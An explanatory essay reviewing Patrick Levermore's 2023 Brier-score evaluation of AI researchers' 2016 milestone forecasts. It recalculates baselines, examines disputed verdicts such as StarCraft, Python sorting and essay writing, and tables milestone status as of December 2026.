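# Patrick Levermore on how accurate long-run AI forecasts have been

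## The 2016 forecasts and why Levermore scored them

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will be able to do essentially all the work that people do, and they often come from surveys of AI researchers. These are usually long-range forecasts, about events ten or more years away. Most of the dates are decades ahead, so nobody can check them yet. Some of the same researchers have also forecast narrower things, such as when a machine will fold laundry or write a passable school essay, and some of those dates have already passed. The question is whether we can learn anything about the distant forecasts from the accuracy of the near ones.

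Patrick Levermore (2023) scored 32 forecasts that machine learning researchers had made in a mid-2016 survey. He published the scores on 1 March 2023, while he was at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for funders and other organisations. He thought the accuracy of the nearer-term forecasts was "probably somewhat informative" about the accuracy of the longer-term ones, and about how far to trust researchers' views of their field in general. He warned that this was "a blog post, not a research report", produced quickly and without his employer's usual checking.

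Levermore's only known work on long-range forecasting is the post and the discussion under it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he comments as PatrickL and now lists his affiliation as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, he answered objections to the scoring and shared a tracker of the milestones. He also wrote a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities on AI safety bounties, which are rewards for finding faults in AI systems.

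For broader evidence on long-range forecasts, Levermore links to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of past forecasting exercises. Its author found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because forecasters had often worded their predictions too loosely for anyone to judge. The 2016 survey's forecasts are easier to judge because respondents gave years and probabilities for tasks that the questionnaire described in some detail.

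### The survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

With a response rate like that, the respondents may have been mostly people with strong opinions about the future of AI. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues left the subject of the survey out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not answered, and judged the differences small. Respondents were somewhat more junior, though, averaging 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for non-respondents. This may not matter much, because neither seniority nor citations predicted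 when a respondent expected human-level AI.

The 32 narrow tasks, or milestones, covered language, vision, games, robotics, music and mathematics. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a page by AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey with academic collaborators, gives their full wording and the median answers. The tasks included playing poker "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", folding laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and composing a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and producing it as a finished audio file. Some were much harder, such as routinely devising and proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

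Each respondent saw four randomly drawn milestones, so far fewer than 352 people contributed to each forecast. Only 24 considered the milestone about the strategy game StarCraft 2, and 52 considered the one about working out the physical laws of a virtual world.

Forecasters estimated when each milestone would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, and the instructions added: "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." This definition keeps commercial interest out of the forecast, since a lab might be able to build a laundry-folding robot but choose not to. However, someone checking the forecast later can see what labs have done but not what they could have done, which is the source of much of the argument over Levermore's scoring.

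Each respondent got the question in one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents estimated in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, they estimated how likely the milestone was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median for a milestone in either form is therefore based on roughly half of an already small group.

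Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers. The earliest date in the other form was ten years out, in mid-2026, and had not arrived when he wrote. Many respondents to the fixed-probabilities question, however, had put their 10% or 50% mark only a few years out.

### Human-level AI in 2056, or in 2061

The survey defined human-level AI as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than in the earlier survey from which Grace and colleagues adapted their definition, which required only a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. The survey also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*.

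In the fixed-probabilities form, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 15 years, a 50% chance within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100 years. Levermore reports the median as 2056, which is 40 years after 2016.

Other accounts of the same survey give 2061, which comes from the paper, where Grace and colleagues combined the answers differently. Each respondent had supplied three points, each a number of years paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to get that person's probability of HLMI by any given year. They then averaged the curves of all respondents, including those who had answered in the fixed-years form, and found that the average reached 50% after 45 years.

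Both figures are valid, but 2056 is the one to compare with Levermore's scores because, like the milestone forecasts he scored, it is a plain median of fixed-probabilities answers.

Five years is a small gap next to others in the same data. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. The survey also asked some respondents about several specific occupations, and then asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. In the fixed-probabilities form, their median for a 50% chance was 90 years, more than twice the figure for HLMI. This is hard to make sense of as a considered view, because occupations are made up of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so full automation of jobs should come no later than HLMI.

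### The same question asked two ways

The two question forms should also give matching answers. Someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of being feasible in ten years should say "ten years" when asked how long it will take to reach a 50% chance, and "50%" when asked how likely it is to be feasible in ten years.

In Levermore's example, the top-forty song, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 10 years, but those asked for the chance within 10 years gave a median of 27.5%. The HLMI answers show the same pattern, with a median of 40 years for a 50% chance but a median chance of 30% within 40 years. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the wording of a question changes the answer although the meaning stays the same.

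AI Impacts described the fixed-years form as consistently producing later forecasts. Levermore doubted the "consistently". He took ten milestones for which both forms had an answer at ten years and compared them. By his count the fixed-years form gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. These are the medians for his ten:

| Milestone | Chance within 10 years, fixed-probabilities form | Chance within 10 years, fixed-years form | Fixed-years forecast is |
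|---|---|---|---|
| Translate speech in a new language, learning from subtitled films | 50% | 30% | later |
| Play a random computer game like a novice | 50% | 25% | later |
| Compose a top-forty song | 50% | 27.5% | later |
| Explain its moves in a game | 50% | 30% | later |
| Make video of a scene from a new angle | 50% | 50% | the same |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | 50% | the same |
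| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | 50% | the same |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 50% | 65% | earlier |
| Imitate a particular artist's new song | 50% | 60% | earlier |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 10% | 20% | earlier |

The table has four later forecasts and three earlier ones, not five and two. Levermore put speech transcription among the later forecasts, but it belongs with the earlier ones because a 65% chance within ten years is more optimistic than a 50% chance.

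The slip worked against his own case, and correcting it makes "consistently" look even weaker, but his sample was unlucky. AI Impacts' medians allow the same comparison for 24 of the 32 milestones, and the fixed-years form is later for 15 of them, the same for five and earlier for four. The widest gaps are among milestones he did not pick. For laundry, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 90% chance at ten years, while the fixed-years group gave ten years a 55% chance. For answering simple factual questions better than an expert, the figures were 90% and 50%. Any single gap could be noise because so few people are behind each median, and "consistently" is still too strong, though "usually" would be fair.

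Grace and colleagues noted that earlier forecasting research had found similar differences between the two forms but gave no clear guidance on which is more accurate, so they averaged them. Levermore could not do that in 2023, so his results describe how well researchers did when they answered in the form that usually produces earlier dates. The other half of the respondents might have scored quite differently.

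### Why experts might be right, and how to tell

Grace and colleagues were unsure whether AI researchers could foresee progress in AI. They cited a long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. Research breakthroughs seem, if anything, harder to foresee than political events. But they also noted that long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular, and that pooling many people's predictions is usually more accurate than relying on one person's. They recognized that the milestones due within a decade would eventually provide evidence of how reliable the experts were. Levermore's post is an early attempt to collect that evidence, although he scored the group's median forecasts rather than those of individuals.

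A forecast that gives a probability is rarely just right or wrong. If someone gives a milestone a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast was poor but not refuted. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

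Suppose a forecaster gives a poker milestone a 90% chance and a laundry milestone a 50% chance, and only the poker one comes true. The poker forecast contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the laundry forecast (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.13. If the poker milestone had also failed, it would have contributed 0.81 and the score would have been 0.53. Because the gaps between forecast and outcome are squared, confident mistakes raise the score far more than cautious ones.

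Levermore gives three reference points for interpreting a score. A perfect forecaster, who gives 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything that does not, scores 0. Forecasting 50% every time always scores 0.25, because each forecast is off by 0.5, which squares to 0.25. Picking probabilities at random between 0% and 100% scores 0.33 on average, because the average square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is one third.

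Commenting under the post as PatrickL, he added a fourth comparison. The respondents had only the 10%, 50% and 90% marks to use, and someone choosing among those three at random would average 0.36. He thought this was a fairer picture of pure guessing, and it makes the researchers' 0.21 look a little better.

None of these standards is hard to meet when most of the events don't happen. If one event in five happens, a person who knows only that rate and forecasts 20% every time scores 0.16, well below 0.25.

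That person would also be perfectly calibrated, which is a separate property. Forecasters are well calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. If they give each of 20 milestones a 10% chance, about two should come true. If eight do, their probabilities for that group were too low, even if their forecasts for other milestones were excellent. Checking calibration takes a fair number of forecasts at each level of probability, and splitting 32 milestones into groups leaves few in each.

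## Turning forecast dates into a score

A Brier score is calculated from one probability and one outcome for each event, but the survey had produced three dates for each milestone. Levermore therefore had to choose a date at which to score the forecasts, convert each milestone's three dates into a probability that AI would have met it by then, and judge which milestones AI had met.

### Reading the forecasts at five and a half years

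Levermore scored the forecasts in February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey, but he used the probability researchers had given each milestone of being feasible within 5.5 years, or by roughly the end of 2021. He left the extra year because "feasible" meant that a leading lab could achieve the milestone within a year. He counted a milestone as met if a lab had publicly achieved it by the time he wrote.

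A fixed cut-off has an advantage over counting which milestones came earlier than forecast and which came later. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the same 32 milestones in 2023 by comparing the year AI met each one with the researchers' 50% date. By his count, six came early and six came late. This even split is weak evidence that the forecasts were unbiased, because all six early milestones had 50% dates in 2026. In 2023, a milestone dated 2026 could be early or still open, but not yet late. A single cut-off avoids this problem because it gives every milestone an outcome.

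Levermore turned the forecast dates into probabilities by giving each milestone the highest of the 10%, 50% or 90% marks whose date had passed by 5.5 years. Researchers gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python code within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so this milestone gets 10%. Four milestones had not reached their 10% date, and he rounded those up to 10%. They were deciphering a newly discovered language, proving publishable theorems, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest, and writing a bestseller.

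Under this rule, 24 milestones get 10%, seven get 50%, and only winning at poker gets 90%. Levermore thought the rule was unfair to the researchers because it usually makes their forecasts look more cautious than they were. He said a better analysis would estimate a full probability curve for each milestone and read off the value at 5.5 years.

### Ten milestones met, about nine expected

Levermore judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to 15. To work out how many the researchers had expected, he estimated by eye the probability each forecast gave of the milestone being met within 5.5 years. Those estimates add up to 9.35, or about nine. The rounded probabilities, which he didn't use for this, add up to only 6.8.

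The totals are close, but researchers could have expected nine milestones, seen ten, and still been wrong about which ones. The Brier score does depend on which ones:

| Probability after rounding | Met | Not met | Share met | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 25% | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 43% | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |

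Adding the errors and dividing by the number of milestones gives the score:

$$B = \frac{6(0.81) + 18(0.01) + 7(0.25) + 0.01}{32} = \frac{6.80}{32} = 0.2125$$

The share of forecasts that came true in each group is a rough check on calibration. Most forecasts in the 10% group had reached a probability between 10% and 50%, so a quarter of the group coming true is not necessarily too many. The other two groups are too small to tell us much.

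More than 70% of the total error comes from six milestones that AI met even though their forecast probability was rounded to 10%. These were making video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing noisy speech, writing Python, explaining moves in a game, answering open-ended questions, and answering questions with no definite answer.

Each of the seven milestones forecast at 50% adds 0.25 to the total whether or not AI met it, so disputing the verdict on laundry or Angry Birds cannot change the researchers' score. But changing a 10% milestone from unmet to met raises the score by 0.025. One such change accounts for the difference between 0.21 and the 0.19 in the first version of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023).

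### Levermore's comparisons

Levermore had no rival forecasters to compare with the researchers, so he invented some by adjusting the researchers' answers. He multiplied all the dates by 1.2 or 1.5 to imitate people who expected slower progress, and divided them by the same amounts to imitate people who expected faster progress. The slower forecasts scored 0.25 and 0.27 (his summary gives the second as 0.26) and the faster ones scored 0.24 and 0.29, all worse than the researchers' 0.21.

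He also randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, so that laundry might get the dates forecast for poker. This keeps the researchers' general level of optimism but removes their views about which tasks were easier. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31.

From these comparisons he concluded that the researchers had done "a fairly good job", though he thought this meant "maybe not a huge amount at this point". He thought readers should move slightly towards trusting the forecasts that nobody can check yet, and away from estimates that differ from them by a factor of more than 1.5 in either direction. He took the shuffle as slight evidence that researchers knew which areas would move fastest, but he thought AI had gone faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Three of the four unmet milestones at 50% are games and the fourth is laundry,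 which fits this pattern.

### Is 0.21 better than guessing?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the researchers' score of 0.21 was only a little better than random. The commenter wrote that random prediction scores 0.25, whether it means saying 50% every time or choosing between 0% and 100% by coin flip. By that standard, Levermore's invented groups with shifted dates mostly matched random prediction or did worse.

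Levermore replied that the coin flip would score 0.5, because half the forecasts would be perfect and half would be as wrong as possible. He thought the fairer baseline was the score of 0.36 from picking at random among 10%, 50% and 90%. The commenter accepted this and withdrew the objection.

Levermore's arithmetic was right, but 0.36 is an easy score to beat. Someone who picks 90% as often as 10% will often be confidently wrong, and a person who knew nothing about AI could avoid that by giving every event the same moderate probability.

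Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, explain why people can disagree about the baseline. The Brier score is "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. An "equitable" score would give every forecaster without skill the same expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no score which simply averages over separate forecasts can be both. A proper score therefore has no single value for "no skill", and the same forecasts can beat random guesses but lose to a constant forecast.

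Their suggestion is to ask whether forecasts beat the best score that an unskilled method could achieve. For the Brier score, that method is to give every event the same probability. If a share $r$ of the events happens and someone forecasts $p$ every time, the score is

$$B = r(1-r) + (p-r)^2$$

This is lowest when $p$ equals $r$.

This check and the ones below are new calculations from the published forecasts and Levermore's list of outcomes. Levermore did not run them himself. AI met ten of the 32 milestones, so the best forecast that gives every milestone the same probability is 31%, which scores 0.215. The researchers scored 0.2125, about 1% better.

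This is a harsh test, because nobody in 2016 knew the figure would be 31%. But a guess didn't have to be very close. Saying 20% for every milestone scores 0.228, and saying 40% scores 0.223. The researchers beat both, though not by much for experts in the field.

Taking the square root of the Brier score, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds do in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, also shows how modest 0.21 is. The square root turns squared errors back into ordinary probabilities. For 0.2125 it is 0.46, so a forecaster who gave 54% to everything that happened and 46% to everything that didn't would get the same score.

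### What the shuffle shows

Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once, so his 0.31 depends partly on luck. The average over all possible shuffles is easy to work out. After a shuffle, any forecast has a 31% chance of landing on a milestone that AI met. The expected squared error is then 0.26 for a 10% forecast, 0.25 for a 50% forecast and 0.56 for the 90% one:

$$\frac{24(0.26) + 7(0.25) + 0.56}{32} \approx 0.27$$

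About one shuffle in six scores 0.31 or worse, so his draw was unlucky. It made the researchers look better by comparison.

The researchers' real forecasts still scored comfortably better than the average shuffle. The milestones that AI met had an average forecast of about 30%, and the others averaged about 17%, which suggests the researchers had some knowledge of which tasks would come first. However, about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts, so chance could plausibly explain the result.

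The researchers beat the shuffle by 0.05 but barely beat the constant 31%, because giving different milestones very different probabilities risks a worse score. They were right often enough to offset the damage from their wrong forecasts, but not much more.

### Did the rounding rule hurt the researchers?

Levermore thought his shortcuts had made the researchers' score 5–10% worse than it should be. If so, the true figure would be around 0.19 or 0.20.

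One way to check is to draw straight lines between the dates, starting from 0% at the time of the survey, and read off the probability at 5.5 years. This gives the Python milestone 24% instead of 10%. The probabilities add up to 9.2 milestones, which supports the estimate Levermore made by eye. But the Brier score rises to 0.216, slightly worse than before.

Rounding down had made some of the researchers' forecasts look better than they were. Without it, the probability for Angry Birds rises from 50% to 80%, phone banking from 10% to 43%, the school essay from 10% to 38% and amateur-level translation from 10% to 35%. Levermore judged that AI had met none of these four milestones, and the losses on them outweigh the gains on milestones such as Python.

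A smooth curve would give somewhat different numbers from a straight line, and three dates per milestone are too few to show which is closer to what respondents had in mind. Nothing here suggests, though, that a finer method would have substantially improved the researchers' score. The choice of cut-off matters more. Without the one-year allowance, the forecasts read at 6.5 years would score 0.23 under the rounding rule.

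The same kind of estimate is possible for the respondents whom Levermore left out, those who had answered the fixed-years question. A commenter suggested converting their ten-year forecasts to an earlier date by assuming that a milestone has the same chance of becoming feasible in each year that it hasn't yet done so:

$$P(5.5) = 1 - (1 - P(10))^{0.55}$$

If the risk is constant, a 50% chance within ten years becomes a 32% chance within 5.5 years. The commenter expected these forecasts to score worse because they usually implied later dates, but doubted that constant risk was a reasonable assumption. Levermore was interested and suggested a straight-line increase instead, but he didn't plan to do the calculation soon.

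With the ten-year medians that AI Impacts published and Levermore's outcomes, the constant-risk and straight-line versions both score 0.20. The group he left out did slightly better, if anything, than the group he scored. The difference is too small to show that one way of asking is more accurate, but the 0.21 doesn't seem to depend on his having chosen the half of the survey with the better score.

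### Checking the shifted dates

The comparisons with earlier and later dates are harder to reproduce. Levermore's stated rule is that a milestone short of its 10% date still gets 10%. This hardly affects the original score, because it applies to only four milestones and AI met none of them. It matters much more when all the dates move later. Multiplying them by 1.5 leaves 19 milestones short of their 10% date, and AI met five of those. The table shows each score with the 10% floor and with 0% in its place:

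| Dates | Levermore's score | Recalculated with the 10% floor | Recalculated with 0% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

His scores for the later dates match only if milestones that haven't reached their 10% date get 0%. That is severe, since a forecaster who gives a milestone a 10% chance within seven years still sees some chance within five. Neither rule gives his 0.29 for dates 1.5 times sooner; both give about 0.25.

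The researchers' own dates still score best, so his main finding holds. But applying the floor throughout gives them a lead of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 in his figures. His advice to discount estimates more than 1.5 times sooner or later than theirs therefore seems rather strong for the evidence.

### Thirty-two milestones are not many

Small leads like these could easily be luck. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, worked out how much a Brier score can vary depending on which events it covers. In their simulated examples with infrequent events, it took a few hundred forecasts to establish that a forecaster had any skill. Ten out of 32 is not especially infrequent, so fewer forecasts might be enough here, but 32 is still very few.

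If the milestones are independent, the standard error of the researchers' score is about 0.05. A 95% interval would run from roughly 0.11, which would be impressive, to 0.32, which would be worse than forecasting 50% every time. Comparisons between two sets of forecasts for the same milestones are less noisy, because both sets are scored against the same outcomes. Even so, when the scores are recalculated with the floor, none of the four leads over the shifted dates reaches twice its standard error.

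The milestones are not really independent either. Alexander reports that judges credited five of them to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. If it had come out a few months later, several outcomes might have changed together, so the standard errors probably understate the real uncertainty.

A single verdict can change the ranking. Levermore counted the milestone about learning to sort long lists of numbers as met, although others disputed this. If he had counted it as unmet, the researchers' score would have stayed at 0.2125, because their forecast gave it a 50% chance. The forecasts with dates 1.2 times later would have improved from 0.2325 to 0.2075, beating the researchers' score.

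## Deciding whether a milestone was met

Survey respondents forecast what a leading lab could do, but Levermore checked what labs had publicly done. Labs may be able to do things they have never tried or announced, so he thought his count of ten milestones was probably too low. He didn't try to correct it by guessing at labs' private abilities, but he asked readers with inside knowledge to contact him.

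### Angry Birds and other untried tasks

The Angry Birds milestone was for an AI to beat the best human players on new levels of the game, in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. The researchers gave this a 50% chance within four years and a 90% chance within six, but no AI had publicly done it by February 2023. Levermore thought this was mostly because no lab had seriously tried.

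A commenter asked how many of the unmet milestones labs could reach within a year if they tried. Levermore picked four tasks: Angry Birds, folding laundry, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and winning at Go after no more practice games than a human champion has played. He thought there was a 40–50% chance that top labs would have managed two of them if they had started a year earlier, though he had considered this estimate for less than 15 minutes.

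Two more successes would hardly have changed the score, because three of the four milestones had a 50% forecast and only Go had a 10% forecast.

Someone could instead judge feasibility directly. AI Impacts' *Atari early* did this for the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games. It concluded that the milestone was more likely than not already feasible, because a well-resourced lab could probably build such a system within a year. Levermore, who wanted a public demonstration, later counted it as unmet. Counting it as met would have raised his score to 0.24. Judging feasibility directly is closer to what the survey asked, but other people can't easily check an opinion about what a lab could do in a year.

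*Atari early* also noted that the website of an Angry Birds contest for AI programs cited the survey as pressure to do better. So some people were trying to do better at the game, but contest entrants may have had far fewer resources than the "best resourced labs" in the survey's definition.

Levermore's 90% interval of seven to 15 milestones met allows a wide range of scores. The true score would be 0.14 if he wrongly counted three of the 10% milestones as met, and 0.34 if he wrongly counted five of them as unmet.

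### The disputed milestones

Levermore at first counted StarCraft as met because of the AI lab DeepMind's AlphaStar system. Scott Alexander, who was also grading the forecasts, objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. The survey's milestone was a system that beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time. Levermore thought this wording could mean professionals in general, whom AlphaStar did beat more than half the time, but more likely meant the very best. AlphaStar had won only two-thirds of its games against the champion Serral, even with Serral playing under heavy restrictions. Levermore changed his verdict to unmet.

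Another commenter thought either verdict was reasonable. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, because a computer that wins by speed alone is boring to watch. The survey question didn't mention a speed limit, and without one AlphaStar might have beaten anyone. The survey also required the system to play from a video of the screen, which AlphaStar didn't do, but the commenter saw no reason why a lab couldn't add that. This is a good argument only if a milestone counts as met once it is feasible, even if no lab has demonstrated it.

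Alexander also persuaded Levermore to change his verdict on explaining moves in a game, this time from unmet to met. Alexander cited Meta's AI for the negotiation game Diplomacy and a chess game in which ChatGPT had explained all its moves before it started making illegal ones. Levermore was "just about convinced" after testing ChatGPT himself. He found its explanations good when they played Scrabble, and when he asked it to imagine watching another AI play an Atari game, it clearly explained what that AI was doing and why.

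This is weak evidence because the milestone was to explain a machine's moves in any game that machines play well, and ChatGPT explained play it had made up for the Atari game. However, the survey required only an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", so a convincing but false one might pass.

The history essay was harder to settle. It had to get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Alexander was surprised that Levermore had counted it as unmet, since essays seemed a central use of ChatGPT. Levermore replied that if ChatGPT had written a whole essay that earned high marks, someone would probably have said so publicly by then. The marks he could find were mediocre. One high school teacher had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a history teacher gave another ChatGPT essay, on the whaling industry, 5 out of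 9, which is a strong pass for British pupils aged 14 to 16 but not a high grade.

Alexander later found better essays written by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Levermore agreed that these met the standard. He kept his verdict because he considered Bing too late for his February 2023 cut-off, though he thought including it would be reasonable. OpenAI had obviously built the underlying model before then, and the survey's definition of "feasible" didn't require a public release.

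The survey's Python milestone required a system to write code that sorts a list when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought language models shouldn't count, because they had trained on public code that included sorting programs. Levermore disagreed because he thought "given" referred to what the system receives when it does the task, not to its training. He compared it with StarCraft, where the system gets a video of the screen during play but could presumably train on other things.

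Stein-Perlman's reading seems better. In the questionnaire AI Impacts printed, several other questions explicitly allow a system to train on other games, images or languages. The Python question does not, and examples of lists being sorted sound like training material.

Stein-Perlman also thought language models shouldn't count for the milestone about sorting very long lists, but he deferred to Levermore's verdict because the evidence came from a different kind of system. That system sorted up to a billion numbers more than three times as fast as a standard method. Its speed doesn't show that it met the milestone, though, because the survey required a system that learned to sort "without being given the form of the solution".

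Alexander had planned to judge the transcription milestone unmet because AI was still worse than the best human transcribers. Levermore pointed out that the survey required only the level of "a typical human". OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition system, came close to professional transcribers in the company's own tests, so he thought it probably beat ordinary people. Alexander accepted this. Another commenter tried Whisper on a noisy recording and thought it did slightly worse than a typical person. This was a fair test, since the milestone included noise and varied accents, but it was only one recording.

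Alexander was least sure about translation, which he had at first counted as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. The survey only required AI to match a person fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. Levermore asked three bilingual friends, and all three thought they translated better than AI. He also noted that the newspaper *Le Monde* still had people select and edit its AI-assisted translations. The newspaper's practice is weak evidence that AI fell short of the survey's standard, because a newspaper needs much better translations than an unskilled person would produce.

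### What each verdict does to the score

The table shows what would happen to the researchers' score of 0.21 if Levermore reversed one verdict and left the others alone.

| Milestone | Forecast after rounding | Levermore's final verdict | Score if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 50% | Not met | 0.21 |
| Explaining moves in a game | 10% | Met | 0.19 |
| History essay | 10% | Not met | 0.24 |
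| Python sorting code | 10% | Met | 0.19 |
| Transcription | 10% | Met | 0.19 |
| Translation | 10% | Not met | 0.24 |

The researchers would score 0.14 if a strict judge rejected the explaining, Python and transcription milestones, and 0.26 if a lenient judge accepted all three along with the essay and translation milestones.

These verdicts also determine whether the researchers beat someone who knew only how many milestones AI would meet and gave each the same probability. That person would do worse than the researchers under the strict verdicts, scoring 0.17, but better under the lenient ones, scoring 0.23. Accepting the essay while keeping the other strict verdicts would be enough to put the researchers behind, with a score of 0.24 to that person's 0.23.

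On 3 March 2023, two days after publishing, Levermore changed the StarCraft milestone from met to unmet and the explaining milestone from unmet to met. The number of milestones met stayed at ten, but the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21, entirely because of the change to explaining.

Levermore thought this weakened his conclusion only slightly, because the scores of the invented groups he had compared with the researchers got worse by a similar amount. That was true of the groups with faster timelines, whose scores rose from 0.21 and 0.26 in his first version to 0.24 and 0.29. The scores of the groups with slower timelines hardly changed, so the researchers' lead over them shrank by about 0.02.

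The AI Impacts blog still has the uncorrected version, with a score of 0.19. The LessWrong copy gives the corrected score of 0.21 in its summary but still has 0.19 in one line further down. In the discussion there, Levermore also gives 0.21 as the score if the essay milestone counts as met, but he calculated that before the correction, and that figure is now 0.24.

### Alexander's grading

In his published grading of the same forecasts, Alexander counted 11 milestones as met, adding the essay to Levermore's ten. This is only weak evidence that the verdicts are right, because the two had already debated them, and by the end Alexander agreed with all of Levermore's verdicts, though with some doubt about translation.

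The essay milestone was Alexander's best example of the researchers' foresight. Their 50% date for it was 2023, and he judged that AI had met it that year. Levermore scored the forecasts as of the end of 2021, when only the 10% date for the essay had passed, so the same success would add a large error to the researchers' score.

Alexander counted six early milestones and six late ones, but his table seems to have more than six late ones. Three milestones were met between six months and a year after their 50% dates, and five more had dates before 2023 and were still unmet. He may have counted the near misses as on time.

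Alexander also wrote that the researchers had been wrong only once at the 90% level, about Angry Birds. But by early 2023 only three milestones had reached their 90% dates: Angry Birds, poker and grouping images of unfamiliar objects. One miss in three is much less impressive than one in 32. The miss is also hard to interpret, since Alexander, like Levermore, was checking what AI had done rather than what was feasible.

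### The milestones at the end of 2026

Levermore's method works badly at the end of 2026, even though the forecasts should be much easier to judge by then. The researchers' 50% dates had arrived for 28 of the 32 milestones. But the survey took place ten and a half years earlier, and his one-year allowance means reading the forecasts at nine and a half years. For 15 milestones the 50% date was exactly ten years after the survey, so his rule still rounds their probabilities down to 10%.

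Drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives a typical milestone among these 15 a probability of about 46%. If AI has met the milestone, the squared error is 0.29, compared with 0.81 for the rounded forecast of 10%. If it hasn't, the error is 0.21, compared with 0.01. In 2023, replacing the rounding rule with straight lines barely changed the score, but it could now change it a lot because almost half the milestones are just short of their 50% dates. A repeat of the exercise should use straight lines, or at least wait until mid-2027, when the rounding rule would move all 15 from 10% to 50% at once.

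The next table applies the survey's wording to ten milestones.

| Milestone | Researchers' 50% date | What the survey asked for | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | Do as well as the best human entrants | Met |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | Routinely and autonomously prove theorems worthy of top journals, and generate them | Uncertain |
| History essay | 2023 | Get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | Met |
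| Translation | 2023 | Match a fluent but unskilled person for most texts and popular languages | Probably met |
| 5 km race | 2026 | Beat the fastest humans through city streets with a two-legged robot | Met, if feasible is enough |
| Reading aloud | 2026 | Be indistinguishable from a voice actor to an expert listener | Uncertain |
| Top-forty song | 2026 | Produce a song good enough to reach the US Top 40 | Uncertain |
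| Laundry | Late 2021 | Fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | Uncertain |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | Beat the best humans on new levels | Uncertain |
| StarCraft | 2021 | Beat the best humans at least half the time from a video of the screen | Uncertain |

The Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America, is the clearest case. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 contest, as two other AI systems had done. The best human entrant scored 110 out of 120, and the median score was 2. One of the other two systems came from Axiom, which received the problems from an official proctor during the exam. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), its system solved eight of them within the exam time. Eight full solutions are worth 80 points, so Axiom's system would not have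 beaten the best human under the exam's time limit, but the survey's wording didn't include one. The surveyed researchers had not expected the chance of this milestone to reach 10% until 2031.

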